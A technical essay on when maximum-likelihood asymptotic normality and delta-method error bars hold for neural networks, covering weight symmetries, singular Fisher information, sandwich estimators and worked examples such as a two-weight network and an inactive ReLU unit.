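# Asymptotic normality of maximum-likelihood estimates and the delta method in over-parameterised neural networks

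## The classical theorem and the delta method

Maximum likelihood is a general method for fitting a statistical model to data. It selects the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. R. A. Fisher introduced the method early in the twentieth century. According to the encyclopedia article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, he offered it as an alternative to least squares, which he criticised because its answer changes with the scale of measurement.

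Asymptotic normality means that, when data are plentiful, a maximum-likelihood estimate differs from the true parameters by a random amount that approximately follows a normal distribution. An analyst can compute the covariance matrix of that distribution from the same data. The delta method turns this matrix into a standard error (the typical size of the error over repeated samples) for any smooth function of the parameters. The analyst can therefore put an error bar on any of the model's predictions after fitting it once.

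A neural network is a parametric model whose parameters are its weights, and it is usually trained by minimising a negative log-likelihood, so the classical method for computing error bars formally applies to it. But the proof behind that method assumes a small model and a large sample. Deep networks are often over-parameterised, meaning that they have more weights than the data can determine, and several steps of the proof then fail. Some of these failures affect only the weights, while others also affect the predictions. Telling them apart requires the proof, which is short.

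### Training as maximum likelihood

Take n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from one distribution, and a model with a vector θ of p parameters that assigns the probability P(y | x, θ) to outcome y at input x. The likelihood of θ is the product of these probabilities over the examples. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign and a division by n turn the sum into the average training loss:

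L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), θ̂, minimises L. In *The Implicit Delta Method*, Kallus and McInerney (2022) include least-squares regression and cross-entropy classification as examples, both with a neural network as the predictor.

A classifier network outputs one probability per class, and its cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed class, which is the formula above.

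Regression needs one more assumption: each outcome equals the network's prediction f(x; θ) plus normal noise with constant variance σ². Then −log P equals (y − f(x; θ))²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not depend on θ, so minimising squared error gives the MLE for any σ². The error bars, however, do depend on σ². Kallus and McInerney estimate it by the average squared residual on the training data, which is sensible when p is small relative to n. If the network fits every training point exactly, the residuals are all zero, so the estimate of σ² is also zero.

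The target of estimation is θ*, the parameter value that minimises the expected loss on a new example. If the model contains the true distribution of the data, θ* is the true parameter. The Fisher information I is a p-by-p matrix, the expected outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood with itself, evaluated at θ*. It measures how precisely the data determine the parameters in each direction.

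### The proof and its conditions

The proof begins with an estimate that is already near its target, so consistency comes first: θ̂ must converge to θ* as n grows. Van der Vaart (1998), in *Mathematische Statistiek*, gives two sufficient conditions. The average loss must approach the expected loss uniformly over all parameter values, and the expected loss must stay a fixed amount above its minimum everywhere outside a neighbourhood of θ*. The second condition is the demand for one best parameter. When the model is correct, van der Vaart gets most of the way there with the inequality log u ≤ 2(√u − 1), which implies

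expected loss at θ − expected loss at θ* ≥ ∫ (√P_θ − √P_θ*)²

where P_θ is the distribution that the model assigns to the data under θ. The right-hand side is zero only if θ and θ* give the same distribution. A wrong distribution therefore always costs something. To conclude that a wrong *parameter* always costs something, one has to add that different parameters give different distributions, which is identifiability, and without it no consistent estimate of the parameter exists. Networks fail here at once, because many weight vectors compute the same function, though the inequality still favours the right function.

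Theorems of this kind concern either the global minimiser or some well-behaved local one. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, points out that under some conditions the global maximiser of the likelihood is the best possible estimate, while under others it is not even consistent and a local maximiser is best. One therefore has to establish consistency for the particular point at which an optimiser stops.

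**Step 1: expand the average gradient around the target.** Write ∇L for the gradient of the average training loss. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the exact identity

∇L(θ̂) = ∇L(θ*) + H̄ (θ̂ − θ*)

in which H̄ is the Hessian of the training loss, averaged along the straight line from θ* to θ̂. Smoothness enters here, since the loss needs second derivatives near θ*. The left-hand side is zero if θ̂ is an exact minimiser in the interior of the parameter space. At an edge it need not be. Suppose, as in one of van der Vaart's exercises, that observations are normal with mean θ and variance 1, that θ cannot be negative, and that the truth is θ = 0. The MLE is the sample mean or zero, whichever is larger, so it equals exactly zero in half of all samples, and no normal curve describes that.

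The argument only needs ∇L(θ̂) to be of smaller order than 1/√n, not exactly zero, because the random gradient ∇L(θ*) is of order 1/√n and anything of smaller order is negligible beside it. With 50,000 training examples, 1/√n is about 0.0045, so the average gradient at the end of training must be small compared with 0.0045 times the typical size of a single example's gradient. An optimiser that stops early may not reach a gradient that small.

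**Step 2 applies the central limit theorem to the gradient.** The vector ∇L(θ*) is an average of n independent terms, one loss gradient sᵢ per training example. Each has expectation zero because θ* is an interior minimum of the expected loss. If the gradients also have finite variance, the theorem implies that √n ∇L(θ*) is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance G* = E[sᵢsᵢᵀ]. The gradient outer-product matrix G, which averages sᵢsᵢᵀ over the training examples, estimates G*. This form of the theorem requires p, the length of the gradient vector, to stay fixed as n grows, so it does not apply when p grows with n.

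**Step 3: apply the law of large numbers to the Hessian.** The Hessian of the training loss is also an average over examples, so at any fixed parameter value it converges to its expectation. H̄, however, is evaluated at a point that depends on the data, so the argument also needs consistency, which pulls the whole line segment towards θ*, and a domination condition, which controls the second derivatives along it. Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, restates the version in Bahadur's lectures, which requires the largest second derivative within some small distance of θ* to have a finite expectation. Then H̄ converges to H*, the Hessian of the expected loss. Fixed p matters again, since all p² entries must converge together.

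**Step 4: invert.** Solving the identity of Step 1 for the error gives

√n (θ̂ − θ*) = −H̄⁻¹ √n ∇L(θ*) + a remainder that vanishes

and the right-hand side converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H*⁻¹G*H*⁻¹. This needs an invertible H*. A direction of θ in which the expected loss is flat has zero curvature, and dividing by it leaves no finite variance.

If the model is correct, H* and G* both equal I, because the model's probabilities sum to one for every θ. Differentiating that sum twice, assuming that the derivative and sum can be interchanged, shows that the expected second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the expected outer product of its gradient with itself. The sandwich H*⁻¹G*H*⁻¹ then reduces to I⁻¹, so √n(θ̂ − θ*) tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹, which is the classical theorem.

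Geyer calls this "arguably the most important equation in theoretical statistics", but notes that it guarantees a good approximation only for some sufficiently large n and gives no way of knowing whether the n at hand is large enough. He recommends simulation. The result can also fail without smoothness. For observations spread uniformly between 0 and θ, the MLE is the largest observation, and van der Vaart shows that its error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n and that n times the error tends to an exponential distribution. Le Cam opened his *Maximum Likelihood* (1990) by remarking that maximum-likelihood estimates misbehave in numerous simple examples.

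The theorem describes the shape of the distribution of θ̂ in the limit, which is slightly weaker than the formula for the variance of θ̂ that people take it to be in practice. Vos quotes Bahadur's own warning on this point. A distribution can look normal in the middle while rare samples give it an infinite variance. For example, when a success rate is estimated from n trials, the error divided by its estimated standard error tends to the standard normal distribution as n grows. But this ratio has no finite variance at any n, because there is some chance that all n trials succeed, which makes the estimated standard error zero.

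The limit can also be a poor guide to what happens at a particular n. Hodges's estimator, which Vos computes exactly, is the sample mean of normal data, halved whenever it lies within n^(−1/4) of zero. Its limiting variance is a quarter of the classical value when the target is exactly zero and equal to the classical value otherwise, so in the limit it looks like an improvement with no drawback. But at n = 1000, its mean squared error for targets around 0.13 is up to six times that of the sample mean. Any estimator that pulls small values towards zero is worth checking at finite n in the same way.

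### Networks with kinks

The proof above differentiates the loss of each example twice. Many networks do not allow this, because their hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, u) for an incoming signal u and so have a kink at u = 0. A sharper theorem covers them, Theorem 5.23 in van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998), which Bloem-Reddy, in *STAT 460/560 Class 12*, restates and proves from two technical lemmas. Its conditions on the loss are these:

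- near θ*, the loss on an example z changes by at most m(z) times the distance that θ moves, where m(z)² has a finite expectation;
- the loss has a first derivative at θ* for almost every example;
- the *expected* loss has a second-order Taylor expansion at θ*, with an invertible matrix of second derivatives.

The estimate must still be consistent, and the gap between its training loss and the minimum must shrink faster than 1/n. This loss condition corresponds to the gradient condition in Step 1, because near a minimum the excess loss grows with the square of the gradient. The limit is the same as before.

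ReLU networks can meet the conditions on the loss because the kink falls at different weights for different inputs, so averaging over a continuous spread of inputs smooths it out. The sample median is the simplest example of this smoothing. It minimises the average of |y − θ|. For a single observation, the slope of this loss jumps from −1 to +1 at θ = y, and the second derivative is zero everywhere else. But the expected loss has second derivative 2d at the median, where d is the probability density of the data there. Since G* is 1, the theorem gives a variance of 1/(4d²n), which is correct.

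Software that averages the second derivatives of individual examples can compute the wrong Hessian. For the median, it would return zero. For a ReLU network, it misses a term proportional to the network's average residual at the inputs where a unit switches on or off. This term is zero if the network predicts the mean outcome correctly at those inputs. Otherwise, the computed Hessian differs from the one in the theorem.

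### When the model is wrong

The four steps do not assume that the model is correct. That assumption is used only afterwards, to merge H* and G*. Without it, the MLE still converges, to the θ* whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio of the true probability to the model's. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Berk and Huber with the first independent treatments of this convergence, and Huber's 1967 paper had already derived the limiting distribution under weak conditions. White added a unified framework for inference when the model may be wrong. If it is wrong, the standard tests are no longer valid, and the estimate may or may not be consistent for a particular quantity of interest.

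The covariance that survives is the sandwich, estimated by

Σ = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n

with H and G computed at θ̂. Geyer explains the name: G is the ham and the two copies of H⁻¹ are the bread.

The filling matters even when we fit a normal distribution to data and estimate its variance v. The normal model gives I = 1/(2v²) for this parameter, which implies a variance of 2v²/n for the estimate. The sandwich gives (κ − 1)v²/n, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the data are. For normal data κ is 3 and the two formulas agree. For data from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, κ is 6, so the model-based standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.6. Van der Vaart simulated the corresponding test of a variance with 20 observations. Under Laplace data, the test rejected a true hypothesis 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

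Suppose a regression uses half the squared residual as its loss, and let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction f(x; θ) with respect to θ. The loss gradient of an example is minus its residual times g(x), so G averages g gᵀ with each example weighted by its squared residual. If the noise has the same variance σ² for every input and the model's mean is correct, G* is σ²H* and the sandwich reduces to σ²H⁻¹/n. If the noise variance depends on the input, only the sandwich accounts for it. Unlike the simpler formula, the sandwich also needs no separate estimate of σ², because multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies H by c and G by c², which leaves Σ unchanged.

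The sandwich estimator corrects the variance but not the bias from a misspecified model. When a regression fits a straight line to a curved relation, the sandwich standard error is correct for the best straight line, but that line may be far from the true mean at a given input. This bias may be small for a very flexible network, but such a network has a large p, which causes other problems for the proof.

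### From parameters to predictions

The delta method estimates the uncertainty of a network's predictions, which is more useful than the standard error of one weight out of a million. Ver Hoef (2012), in *Who Invented the Delta Method?*, traced the method to a forgotten article in a little-known journal. According to the blog post *Dawn of the δ-method* (2016), this was a 1938 note by Robert Dorfman. Stephen Portnoy then pointed out that Joseph Doob had called the method "well-known" in 1935, citing earlier work by T. L. Kelley and Sewell Wright. A later review, *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results*, concludes that nobody knows for certain when the first paper appeared.

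The argument is one line of calculus. Close to θ*, a differentiable prediction is nearly linear in θ:

f(x; θ̂) − f(x; θ*) ≈ g(x)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)

A linear function of a normal vector is normal, so the prediction error is approximately normal with variance g(x)ᵀΣg(x). This is the delta variance, and its square root is the standard error of the prediction. Van der Vaart's proof requires f to be differentiable only at θ*, which suits ReLU networks because for most inputs no hidden unit is exactly at its kink.

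Kallus and McInerney also require the limiting variance to be positive. If the gradient g(x) is zero, the linear term disappears and the prediction varies with the square of the parameter error, so a reported standard error of zero is wrong.

With the sandwich for Σ, the delta variance also splits into contributions from single training examples:

g(x)ᵀΣg(x) = (1/n²) Σᵢ (g(x)ᵀH⁻¹sᵢ)²

To first order, deleting example i and refitting changes the prediction at x by g(x)ᵀH⁻¹sᵢ/n. The delta variance is therefore large where the prediction depends heavily on a few examples, and small where deleting any one example would have little effect.

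A fitted regression gives two intervals that people often confuse. The 95% confidence interval f(x; θ̂) ± 1.96 √(delta variance) is for the mean prediction f(x; θ*). A prediction interval is for one new outcome, whose noise adds σ² to the delta variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the delta standard error at some input is 0.3, the confidence interval is ±0.59 and the prediction interval is ±3.96. With a hundred times as much data, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.06, but the prediction interval shrinks only to ±3.92. In machine-learning terms, which Kallus and McInerney use, the delta variance measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data reduce, and σ² measures *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data there are.

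The prediction interval also assumes that the noise is close to normal; otherwise the factor 1.96 is wrong. The central limit theorem makes the estimation error normal because that error averages over many examples, but the theorem doesn't apply to the noise in a single outcome. A prediction interval hardly makes sense for a classifier. A patient with a predicted survival probability of 0.9 will either live or die, and the probability already expresses that uncertainty. The confidence interval measures how precisely the data determine the 0.9.

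### A survival rate over ten years

Suppose that 90 of 100 patients survive the first year after a treatment. The MLE of the one-year survival rate θ is 0.9. The Fisher information per patient is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, and the 95% interval is 0.84 to 0.96.

If the yearly rate stays constant, the estimated ten-year rate is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The derivative of θ¹⁰ is 10θ⁹, which is 3.87 at θ = 0.9, so the delta-method standard error is 3.87 × 0.03 = 0.116 and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.58.

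Another way to get an interval for the ten-year rate is to raise the end points of the one-year interval to the tenth power. Because θ¹⁰ increases with θ, the resulting interval contains the ten-year rate exactly when the one-year interval contains the one-year rate. It runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Both procedures are correct in the limit, but at n = 100 their end points differ by up to 0.08 because θ¹⁰ curves enough between 0.84 and 0.96 that its tangent at 0.9 approximates it poorly. *Explanation of the delta method* (Feiveson) gives the general rule that the approximation is good only if the estimate is very likely to be close to its mean. With 10,000 patients and the same rate, the delta method gives 0.326 to 0.371, and transforming the end points gives 0.327 to 0.372.

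The normal approximation can be applied on scales other than those used for the two intervals above. On the log-odds scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), the estimate is 2.20 with standard error 0.33. Converting the resulting interval back to a one-year rate and raising it to the tenth power gives 0.14 to 0.57. Some scales work better than others. Van der Vaart simulated a nominal 95% interval for a correlation coefficient, using a scale on which the variance no longer depends on the true correlation. Coverage was 92% to 93% with 15 observations and 93% to 94% with 25.

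For a classification network, the natural counterpart is to compute the delta interval for the last layer's log-odds and then convert its end points to probabilities, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. This handles only the curvature of the final conversion. The log-odds are themselves a curved function of the weights, and no monotone function of one variable removes that curvature.

### Conditions that a deep network puts in doubt

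| Condition | Where the argument uses it | Trouble in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| One best parameter | Consistency | Reordering the hidden units changes θ and leaves every prediction alone |
| Consistent estimate | Steps 1 and 3 | The point that training reaches depends on the random initial weights |
| Interior, finite optimum | Steps 1 and 2 | If the network can classify every training example correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite minimiser exists |
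| Smooth loss | Steps 1 and 3 | ReLU kinks; a twice-differentiable expected loss is enough |
| Fixed p as n grows | Steps 2 and 3 | p often exceeds n, and G then has rank at most n |
| Invertible I | Step 4 | Some directions have no curvature, so the inverse does not exist |
| Average gradient smaller than order 1/√n | Step 1 | Early stopping leaves a gradient; weight decay leaves one equal to −λθ̂ |
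| Prediction nearly linear over the spread of θ̂ | Delta method | In flat directions the weights can move a long way |

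## Weights that can change without changing the function

Many weight vectors compute the same function, so a network's true parameter is a set of points rather than a single point. If these points are isolated, the classical theorem still holds around each of them. If the set contains a curve, the Fisher information I is singular all along the curve and the theorem gives no covariance matrix for the weights, although many predictions still have a well-defined variance.

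### Isolated copies of the optimum

Consider a network with one hidden layer of d units,

f(x; θ) = c + Σₖ aₖ tanh(wₖᵀx + bₖ)

where wₖ and bₖ are the input weights and bias of unit k and aₖ is its output weight. Exchanging two units, along with all their weights, only reorders the sum. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of aₖ, wₖ and bₖ together changes nothing either. Counting the original, these symmetries give d! × 2ᵈ weight vectors with the same function: 8 for two hidden units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

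Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network of this kind has no other symmetries, as long as no unit is redundant. According to Allende, Moraga and Salas (2002), in *Artificial Neural Networks in Time Series Forecasting*, a unit is redundant if its output weight is zero, if its input weights are all zero, or if it has the same input weights and bias as another unit (for tanh, the same up to sign). When a unit is redundant, some weights can change without changing the function. For example, if two units share their input weights and bias, only the sum of their output weights affects the function.

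Close to any one copy the expected loss has a single minimum, so the classical proof works there, with θ* defined as the copy nearest to θ̂. Without a convention like this, the estimated weights are not asymptotically normal. If an analyst retrained the ten-unit network many times from random starting weights, the results would cluster around billions of different points, and any output weight would average about zero, because each copy has a partner in which that weight has the opposite sign. Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, cite Sussmann's result to justify working near only one copy.

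### White's theorem for networks

White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the classical theorem to neural networks. Rivals and Personnaz (2004), in *No Free Lunch with the Sandwich*, give the least-squares version, which assumes that the examples (x, y) are independent draws from one distribution and that a weight vector θ*, "supposed unique for simplicity", minimises the expected squared error. The estimated weights θ̂ are then asymptotically normal with the sandwich covariance, whether or not the network can represent the true function. θ* need only be unique near the point that θ̂ approaches, so isolated copies of it elsewhere do not affect the result.

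The assumption about the inputs matters in practice. Rivals and Personnaz constructed an example in which the inputs are fixed in advance and spaced evenly around zero. The outcome is the constant 1 plus noise of variance 1, so the model θx is wrong. The variance of √n θ̂ tends to 1, but the sandwich estimate tends to 2 because it also includes the variation that would come from drawing new inputs. Random inputs remove this bias, but the estimate can still be very noisy. When they fitted a single tanh unit to 100 examples of a function it could not represent, the sandwich variance was right on average, but its standard deviation over training sets was almost twice its mean.

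White also discussed testing whether an input matters by testing whether all the weights leaving it are zero. The result does not depend on the order or signs of the hidden units, but McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models*, know of nobody who has used the test in practice, and they suspect that unidentifiable weights are the reason. They recommend small networks with a little weight decay to stabilise the covariance. Classical inference on weights is workable for a network the size of their model of annual medical charges, which has two hidden units and 21 weights. Its cross-validated error is 4.63 thousand dollars, against 6.11 for linear regression.

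### The same error bar at every copy

Hwang and Ding (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks*, accepted that the earlier theory does not suit the weights, and argued that the identifiability problem "disappears in prediction". The reason is an invariance. Let P be the matrix that exchanges units or flips signs, so that Pθ computes the same function as θ. Moving to the copy Pθ turns the covariance matrix Σ into PΣPᵀ and the prediction gradient g into (Pᵀ)⁻¹g. In the delta variance these changes cancel:

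gᵀP⁻¹ · PΣPᵀ · (Pᵀ)⁻¹g = gᵀΣg

It therefore makes no difference to the error bar which of the 3.7 billion copies the optimiser finds.

Allende and colleagues restate the assumptions behind the resulting intervals:

- the noise is independent of the inputs and has constant variance;
- the inputs are independent draws from a distribution that covers the whole input space;
- the activation function is a smooth sigmoid that satisfies a linear-independence condition;
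- the number of hidden units is known, and none is redundant;
- θ* lies in the interior of a bounded region, and θ̂ is the global minimiser over that region.

The linear-independence condition makes I invertible. For the network above, the entries of the gradient are the constant 1 and, for each hidden unit with incoming signal u, the functions tanh(u), a·tanh′(u) and a·x·tanh′(u). A flat direction would be a nontrivial combination of these functions that equals zero at every input, which the condition rules out. *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets* (Weihs and Jastrow, 2020) states that the logistic function satisfies the condition.

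The hardest assumption to meet is that the number of units is known. In theory, excluding redundant units loses no generality, since deleting one leaves the function unchanged, but an analyst who has to guess the number may well fit too many. One remedy that Allende and colleagues describe is to leave out each example in turn, record how often the prediction interval contains the omitted outcome, and choose the network with the shortest intervals among those with coverage close to 95%.

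Hwang and Ding applied their theory to forecasting electrical load. Allende and colleagues used the same formula for monthly totals of airline passengers, fitting a network with one hidden unit and six weights to 119 usable months and forecasting the next twelve. At least three of the twelve totals fell outside their 95% intervals, which would happen about 2% of the time if the intervals were correct and the errors independent. With about twenty observations per weight, a lack of identifiability is unlikely to be the cause. The inputs were past values of a growing series, so they were neither independent nor drawn from one distribution, and the invariance argument does not address that problem.

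### Curves of equivalent weights

ReLU units have a different kind of symmetry. Since max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for any positive c, multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the network's function unchanged. As c varies, the weights trace a curve. A layer of 1,000 ReLU units has 1,000 such curves through every typical weight vector.

Let v be the direction of one of these curves at θ. No prediction changes along it, so g(x)ᵀv = 0 for every x, and in a regression with noise variance σ²

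vᵀIv = E[(g(x)ᵀv)²]/σ² = 0

The matrix I is therefore singular, so Step 4 of the classical proof, which inverts it, fails. Softmax classifiers have additional flat directions, whatever their activation function. For any given input, adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

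In many ReLU networks, permuting units and rescaling weights are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, proved this for deep fully connected networks under a sufficient condition on the weights. If a network that meets the condition agrees with another of the same architecture on a suitable set of inputs, the two have the same weights up to permutation and positive rescaling. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and some unit switches on or off at each boundary between regions. The proof goes layer by layer, recovering each unit's input weights and bias from the position of its boundary. Charles Fefferman proved a similar theorem for deep tanh networks in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

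These theorems assume perfect knowledge of the function, so they don't guarantee everything a statistician needs. A parameter can be identifiable and still have zero Fisher information. In the model f = θ³, different values of θ always give different predictions, but the derivative is zero at θ = 0. Identifiable weights can also be very unstable. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result that, for any architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose functions shrink uniformly to zero while every set of weights that computes them grows without bound. A fitted function can therefore be close to the true function while its weights are far from the true weights, which is why Hwang and Ding's bounded region is a real restriction.

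### Why predictions can stay normal

Suppose that I has rank r at θ* and at every nearby θ. The constant-rank theorem then gives local coordinates for the weights, r determined coordinates φ and p − r flat coordinates ψ, such that the distribution of the data depends only on φ. In terms of φ, the model is an ordinary one with r parameters, a single best value nearby and an invertible r-by-r information matrix. If the fitted function is consistent and the weights stay in the region where the rank is r, the classical theorem applies to φ. The data do not determine ψ, so its final value depends on the optimiser.

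A prediction that depends only on φ is a smooth function of an asymptotically normal vector, and the delta method works as before. Nobody has to find φ to use this, because the same variance comes directly from the original weights:

delta variance = g(x)ᵀI⁺g(x)/n

Here I⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts I in the directions that the data determine and maps the flat directions to zero. The formula is valid if g(x) lies in the range of I, meaning g(x)ᵀv = 0 for every flat direction v. Then g = Iu for some vector u, and gᵀI⁺g = uᵀII⁺Iu = uᵀIu. Any other matrix M with IMI = I gives the same answer, so the result does not depend on the choice of generalised inverse or on the units of the weights.

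When the range condition holds, gᵀI⁺g is the largest value of (gᵀv)²/(vᵀIv) over all directions v that are not flat. This ratio is the squared change in the prediction divided by the Fisher information along v. When the condition fails, some flat direction changes the prediction. The denominator is then zero while the numerator is not, and the variance is infinite. The pseudo-inverse still gives a finite value because it discards the part of g that lies along flat directions.

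In a softmax classifier, for example, the gradient of a single logit fails the condition because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits meets the condition, at least for this symmetry. Intervals for a classifier should therefore be for log-odds between classes, never for a single raw logit.

### A network with two weights

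The smallest network with a continuous symmetry is f(x) = abx, with one input, one hidden unit and no activation function. Let the outcomes be abx plus noise of variance σ². The data determine the product ab and nothing else. The gradient is g(x) = (bx, ax), so the information matrix is

I = (E[x²]/σ²) · [b², ab; ab, a²]

with a semicolon between its rows. Its determinant is proportional to a²b² − (ab)² = 0. The flat direction is (a, −b), which increases a and decreases b in proportion. The pseudo-inverse is

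I⁺ = σ²/(E[x²](a² + b²)²) · [b², ab; ab, a²]

The gradient at a new input x₀ is x₀(b, a). It is orthogonal to (a, −b), so the range condition holds. Multiplying out gives a factor of (a² + b²)² in the numerator, which cancels the one in the denominator:

g(x₀)ᵀI⁺g(x₀)/n = x₀²σ²/(nE[x²])

The individual weights cancel, leaving the same variance as linear regression through the origin with the slope ab as its single parameter. With σ = 1, E[x²] = 1 and n = 100, the standard error at x₀ = 2 is 0.2, whether training stopped at (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−0.01, −600).

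The weight a by itself has no standard error, because its gradient (1, 0) is not orthogonal to the flat direction. The pseudo-inverse formula still gives 0.023 at (2, 3) and 0.016 at (1, 6), although the data and the function are the same in both cases.

The calculation holds unless a = b = 0, where the gradient vanishes and the rank of I drops from 1 to 0. At such points, asymptotic normality never holds for the redundant parameters, as *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Least-Squares Estimators in Unidentifiable Models* (Hayasaka et al., 2004) found for simpler models.

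### Ill-conditioning as a warning

The rank of I is rarely obvious, because rounding errors and finite samples turn zero eigenvalues into small nonzero ones. Rivals and Personnaz (2000) worked with the Jacobian J, the n-by-p matrix whose rows are the gradients g(xᵢ)ᵀ. For least squares, JᵀJ/(nσ²) estimates I. They used the classical interval, built from the variance σ²g(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g(x) with a Student factor for small samples. They list four requirements: a network that can represent the true function, a Jacobian of rank p, a global minimum, and enough data for the network to be almost linear in its weights over the spread of θ̂.

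When these conditions held, the linear expansion worked well. In one simulation, the true function was a network with two tanh units and seven weights, and the network was refitted to each of 10,000 simulated training sets of 50 examples. The delta-method variance estimate from a single training set was close to the variance across the refits. With two inputs, nine weights and 100 examples, the estimate was again satisfactory, except in one corner of the input space where examples were scarce and the function was steep.

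They check the condition number of J, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Forming JᵀJ squares this ratio, and double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so they reject any network whose condition number is much above 10⁸. A typical cause of a large condition number is a saturated tanh unit, whose output stays at +1 or at −1 across all training examples. The column of J for its output weight is then constant, like the column for the output bias, and the columns for its input weights are zero.

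They tried the test on noisy samples of a smooth oscillating curve that none of the compared networks can represent exactly. The error ratio below is the estimated leave-one-out error divided by the training error.

| Hidden units | Weights | Condition number, n = 200 | Error ratio, n = 200 | Condition number, n = 30 | Error ratio, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.1 |
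| 2 | 7 | 10³ | 1.1 | 10⁶ | 2.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 10⁶ | 1.1 | 10³ | 3.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 10² | 1.1 | 10⁴ | 6,100 |
| 5 | 16 | 10⁶ | 1.2 | 10¹⁵ | rejected |
| 6 | 19 | 10⁷ | 1.2 | – | – |
| 7 | 22 | 10¹¹ | rejected | – | – |

More data allow a larger network before its weights become redundant. The test detects this redundancy, but not overfitting or underfitting. With 30 examples, the four-unit network passes easily, even though its leave-one-out error is 6,100 times its training error. The two-unit network had the lowest leave-one-out error at that sample size, but it is too small to fit the curve. Across half of the input range, its output is flat and misses the oscillations. Its error bar is narrowest there, because most of the weights have no influence on a flat output, which makes the delta variance small and constant.

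The test would also reject every ReLU network, since the rescaling symmetry of each active hidden unit gives J a singular value of exactly zero. These zeros do not harm predictions. A useful test would check whether J has other small singular values that the known symmetries don't explain, and whether the gradient at the input of interest points along the corresponding singular vectors.

### A unit that the training data never switch on

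If we train f(x) = cx + a·max(0, x − 5), with weights c and a, on 100 examples with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4 and noise variance 1, the ReLU unit outputs zero on every training input. The loss therefore does not depend on a, so training leaves a at its random starting value.

At x₀ = 7 the unit is on, and the prediction is 7c + 2a. Its gradient is (7, 2), while the flat direction is (0, 1), so the range condition fails. The mean of x² is 5.33, so the pseudo-inverse, which drops the 2, gives a variance of 49/(100 × 5.33) and a standard error of 0.30. If the starting value of a comes from a standard normal distribution, however, predictions at x₀ have a standard deviation of about 2.0 across repeated training runs. The rank of I is constant here and the classical theorem holds for c, but the data do not determine this prediction. No theorem about identifying weights can help, because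 the unit's boundary lies outside the region where there are data.

A sigmoid unit's gradient on the training inputs may be tiny, but it is never zero, so I remains invertible in principle. The delta variance at x₀ is then very large, which fairly reflects how little the data constrain the prediction there. Numerical software can hide this uncertainty, because pseudo-inverse routines treat singular values below some tolerance as zero. Weihs and Jastrow adopted the Moore–Penrose inverse because inputs far from a decision border could have very large intervals, or none at all. In their example, with 52 people in three classes, the mean interval length was 0.662 with one hidden unit and 0.002 with two. An interval of 0.002 for a class probability is not credible with so few observations. The two-unit network classified every training example correctly, so near-zero residuals probably shrank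 the intervals as well.

A direct check is to compute g(x₀) − II⁺g(x₀), the part of the prediction gradient that lies in flat directions. This part is (0, 2) in the ReLU example and zero at every input in the abx network. When it is clearly nonzero, the correct interval is unbounded unless the analyst uses information from outside the data. The check needs a tolerance and, for a large network, a numerical approximation of I that distinguishes flat directions from poorly determined ones.

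## Networks with more hidden units than the truth needs

The constant-rank argument, which shows that predictions remain approximately normal despite harmless symmetries, assumes that I has the same rank at θ* as at nearby weights. If the network has more hidden units than the true function needs, the rank is lower at θ* than nearby, and even the predictions are no longer approximately normal.

### Redundant units and the rank of I

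In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu gave an exact condition for I to be singular in networks with one hidden layer. He published the full proof in 1996. He assumed logistic hidden units and an input density that is continuous and positive everywhere. I is then singular if and only if some hidden unit is redundant, as defined in Sussmann's theorem. The proof supposes that no unit is redundant and that some linear combination of the network's partial derivatives is zero at every input. Fukumizu extends the inputs to complex numbers, where the logistic function has poles. Units with different input weights and biases have poles in different places, so the poles cannot cancel, and every coefficient must be zero. Deleting the redundant units therefore makes I invertible without changing the function.

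Less is known about deep networks. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) cites the 1996 theorem as a result on deep networks, but the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Fefferman's theorem identifies the weights of a deep tanh network, but identifiability does not guarantee that I is invertible, as the model f = θ³ showed. For deep ReLU networks, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that the rescaling symmetry makes I singular at every nontrivial weight vector. The important question for ReLU networks is therefore whether the rank of I at θ* is lower than its rank nearby.

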